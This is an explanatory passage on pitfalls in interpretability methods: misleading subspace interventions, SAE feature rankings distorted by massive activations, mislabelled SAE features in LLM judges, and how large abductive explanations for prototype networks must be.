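An intervention can produce exactly the predicted change and still be wrong about how the model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply outputs its input. Given x, it computes the hidden representation (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x.

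The information travels through the third unit. The first unit also contains x, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but its value is always zero.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 ignores the third unit, which normally carries the number to the output. For x = 1, the hidden representation is (1, 0, 1). We replace its value along v with the value for x = 5. This changes the representation to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be for x = 5. The disconnected unit's value differs between the two inputs, so the edit along v also changes the dormant unit, which affects the output.

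Examples would make the mistake more convincing. The activation along v is x/√2, so sorting inputs by activation also sorts them by x. A label such as "the size of the input" would predict both the activation and the effect of the edit, even though the network doesn't use this direction.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model is given an unfinished sentence that first names Mary and John, then has John giving something to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". It tracks whether the repeated name came first or second in the first clause. The researchers searched the hidden units of one MLP layer (a layer that processes each token separately) for a direction that carries this information. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence with the names in the opposite order reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average.

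Copying the layer's entire activation, which includes this direction, instead increased that preference by 8%. The layer's output weights map at least 2,304 of its 3,072 hidden dimensions to zero. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The removed part had no effect on its own.

They also found a direction in the residual stream (the running representation to which every layer adds its output) that passes this check. It changed the model's preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference on average, and by 127.5% after a similar removal. They therefore ask for evidence beyond a changed answer, rather than rejecting interventions along single directions.

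One objection is that the MLP layer might contain two real signals about the name's position that normally cancel out, so editing one would expose a real part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues think this is implausible because the same thing would have to happen in nearly every MLP layer located between two parts of the model that exchange such information.

The risk is probably lower for a typical SAE feature, because SAE training doesn't search for directions that change a particular answer. It rises again when someone tries thousands of features and keeps the one with the strongest effect. If the SAE is trained on the hidden activations of an MLP layer, it's easy to separate the part of the decoder vector that the layer's output weights map to zero from the rest.

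An intervention can also miss a feature that the model uses. If two routes carry the same information, switching off one of them may not change the output.

### When one direction dominates

People often rank features by how much the model's prediction error rises when they remove each one, and then study the highest-ranked ones. Delisle and Tan show that in many models these features are largely an accident of SAE training.

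The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the representation at a few token positions. They make one direction, the first principal component (PC1), account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models tested. An SAE has to reconstruct PC1, but it can do so in many ways. It might use one feature with a decoder vector of (1, 0) and an activation of 80, where the first number is PC1 and the second stands for everything else. Or it might use two features with decoder vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 50. The two features' contributions also add up to (80, 0), because their second components cancel.

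If we remove the second of these features, the sum becomes (40, 30). The representation loses half of its PC1 component and gains a component of 30 outside PC1 that was never there. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1, which alone caused 88–100% of the average damage. So most of the features' apparent importance came from breaking a cancellation. Keeping the reconstruction error wouldn't help, because the edit still subtracts the same vector.

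The features an SAE learns depend on the random start of its training. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second SAE trained on the same data, while about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features had none. So a neuron dictionary built from another run would have mostly different pages for the features that seem to matter most.

The replacement value also matters. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan replaced each activation with a random draw from the feature's own values, and only 4% of the top 50 had a match in another run. When they drew only nonzero values and replaced activations only where the feature was already active, 83% had a match. On Pythia-1.4B, the second method gave only 27.5%, so drawing from the feature's own values doesn't reliably solve the problem.

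A simple remedy for an existing SAE is to exclude from the ranking every feature whose decoder vector has a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. In the affected models, this removed at most 4% of active features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 had a match. The new top features in GPT-2 looked much less important, with an average effect of 0.013 compared with 0.097 for the old ones. But the new features were better for editing. In the test with "is" and "are", success rose from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2 and to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B.

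The two Gemma 2 models did not have this problem, and between 87% and 92% of their top features already had a match. Measuring the share of variance along PC1 is a quick way to check whether a given model and layer are at risk.

### Features for quality with labels about numbers

Sometimes a feature is clearly related to a task, but its label is about something else. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They recorded SAE features at the last token before the rating, then selected those that were active disproportionately often on summaries that experts had rated well, or on those rated badly.

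In Gemma 3, this procedure selected 42 to 87 features per criterion, with 140 different features in all. It selected only 2 to 5 per criterion when the experts' ratings were shuffled. Simple classifiers trained on the selected features agreed with the experts fairly well. For coherence, they scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.50 for Gemma's own ratings.

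Neuronpedia had labels for 113 of the 140 features. Of these, 36 were about numbers or quantities, 21 about code or markup, 6 about greetings, and 50 about other topics with no obvious connection to judging text. A search for words related to the four criteria matched 13% of the entries, but most of the matches were spurious. For example, "structure" matched "code structure delimiters". Only a few labels, such as "errors and mistakes", were about writing quality.

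There are several possible reasons for this mismatch, and they call for different tests.

*The labels may be inaccurate.* A small language model wrote them from the examples that activated each feature most strongly, and Meng and colleagues found few accurate labels when they checked another SAE for Gemma 3 27B. Relabelling the same features with a stronger model and examples from the whole activation range would show how much of the mismatch remains.

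The labels may be right only for ordinary text, because the examples came from a general web corpus. A feature that is most active on sums in arithmetic problems may also be weakly active on bad summaries, and its top examples would not show this. To check, one would collect new examples from the judging prompts.

*The features may help produce the rating.* The judge is about to output a digit, so a feature for the number 3 might be active whenever the judge is likely to give a 3. This would explain why many of the labels are about numbers. But it can't explain everything, because classifiers that used the judge's probabilities for all five ratings reached only 0.51 for coherence, compared with 0.68 for those that used the features.

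*The judge may not use the features at all.* Haldar and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational. Intervening on a feature could help test whether the judge uses it. Raising a feature that only helps to write "3" should pull both high and low ratings towards 3, while raising one that represents a flaw should lower them. If neither happens, even with larger edits, the feature may only correlate with quality, although another route through the model could also hide its effect.

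The labels are therefore no reason to doubt the classifiers, but we also can't conclude from the classifiers' success that the judge represents summaries in terms of numbers and code.

### Enough prototypes to guarantee the answer

In a prototype network, the scores determine the answer, but a display usually shows only a few of them. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two species of penguin and five prototypes. The table shows each prototype's weight for the two species and its scores on two photographs.

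| Prototype | Weight, emperor | Weight, royal | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total, emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Total, royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

A display of the most similar prototype would show the royal beak, with a score of 8, for both photographs. But the network classifies the first as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor, so the royal beak can't be sufficient for the answer "royal".

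An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the network's internal representation that guarantees its answer. The simplest way to build one is to add prototypes from highest score to lowest. No hidden prototype can score higher than the lowest-scoring one shown, so each addition also caps the scores of those still hidden. After each step, the method gives the hidden prototypes the permitted scores that would most favour a rival species, and it stops when no rival can win even with those scores.

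If the explanation for the first photograph shows only the royal beak, every other score could be as high as 8, and the emperor could win. Adding the neck patch, which scores 3, means the other three prototypes can score at most 3. In the worst case, the emperor beak and the back both score 3 and the crest scores 0. The royal penguin then still wins by 95 points to 81, so the two prototypes guarantee the answer. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because its low score limits how high the prototypes not shown can score.

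Real networks need far more than two prototypes. Soria and colleagues measured the average size of these sets for ProtoPNets trained on different image collections.

| Images | All predictions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Cats and dogs | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |

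They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations, which show a fixed number of prototypes such as ten, are misleading. The averages don't quite support "nearly all" for cars. Correct predictions on cars need an average of 12.3 prototypes, but many photographs may need fewer than ten while a few need dozens. The conclusion is much safer for birds.

"Misleading" also has a strict meaning here, because the guarantee covers every permitted combination of scores, including combinations that no photograph would produce. A display of ten prototypes can therefore fail this test even if every real bird with those ten scores belongs to the predicted species. Such a display doesn't prove the prediction, and a viewer who takes the ten patches as the complete reason for it assumes more than the patches establish.

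A second method uses the geometry of the latent space to tighten the limits. If a latent patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. The method lists pairs of an image location and a prototype, then removes any pair that the guarantee doesn't need. The lists are still very long. For bird images, correct predictions needed 671 pairs on average, and wrong ones needed all 98,000 (2,000 prototypes times 49 locations).

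Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the approach to other kinds of prototype network. On birds, adding prototypes in order of score gave these sizes:

| Network | Average number of prototypes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 218 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 211 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | 44 |
| TesNet | 58 | 156 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 38 |

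Guarantees are easier with PIP-Net because its weights are never negative and most are zero, so a hidden channel can raise the scores of only the few species it is connected to. But this advantage depends on the images and the method. For cats and dogs, the same procedure needed 131 of PIP-Net's channels but only 99 of ProtoPNet's prototypes. Starting from the channels with a nonzero weight for the predicted breed reduced PIP-Net's number to 30.

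Few people would read 30 patches, let alone 314. A display can show only the top ten if it also gives their scores and weights and states whether those ten patches guarantee the prediction. The size of the full set is useful even without looking at the patches, since it was more than ten times as large for wrong predictions on cars as for correct ones.
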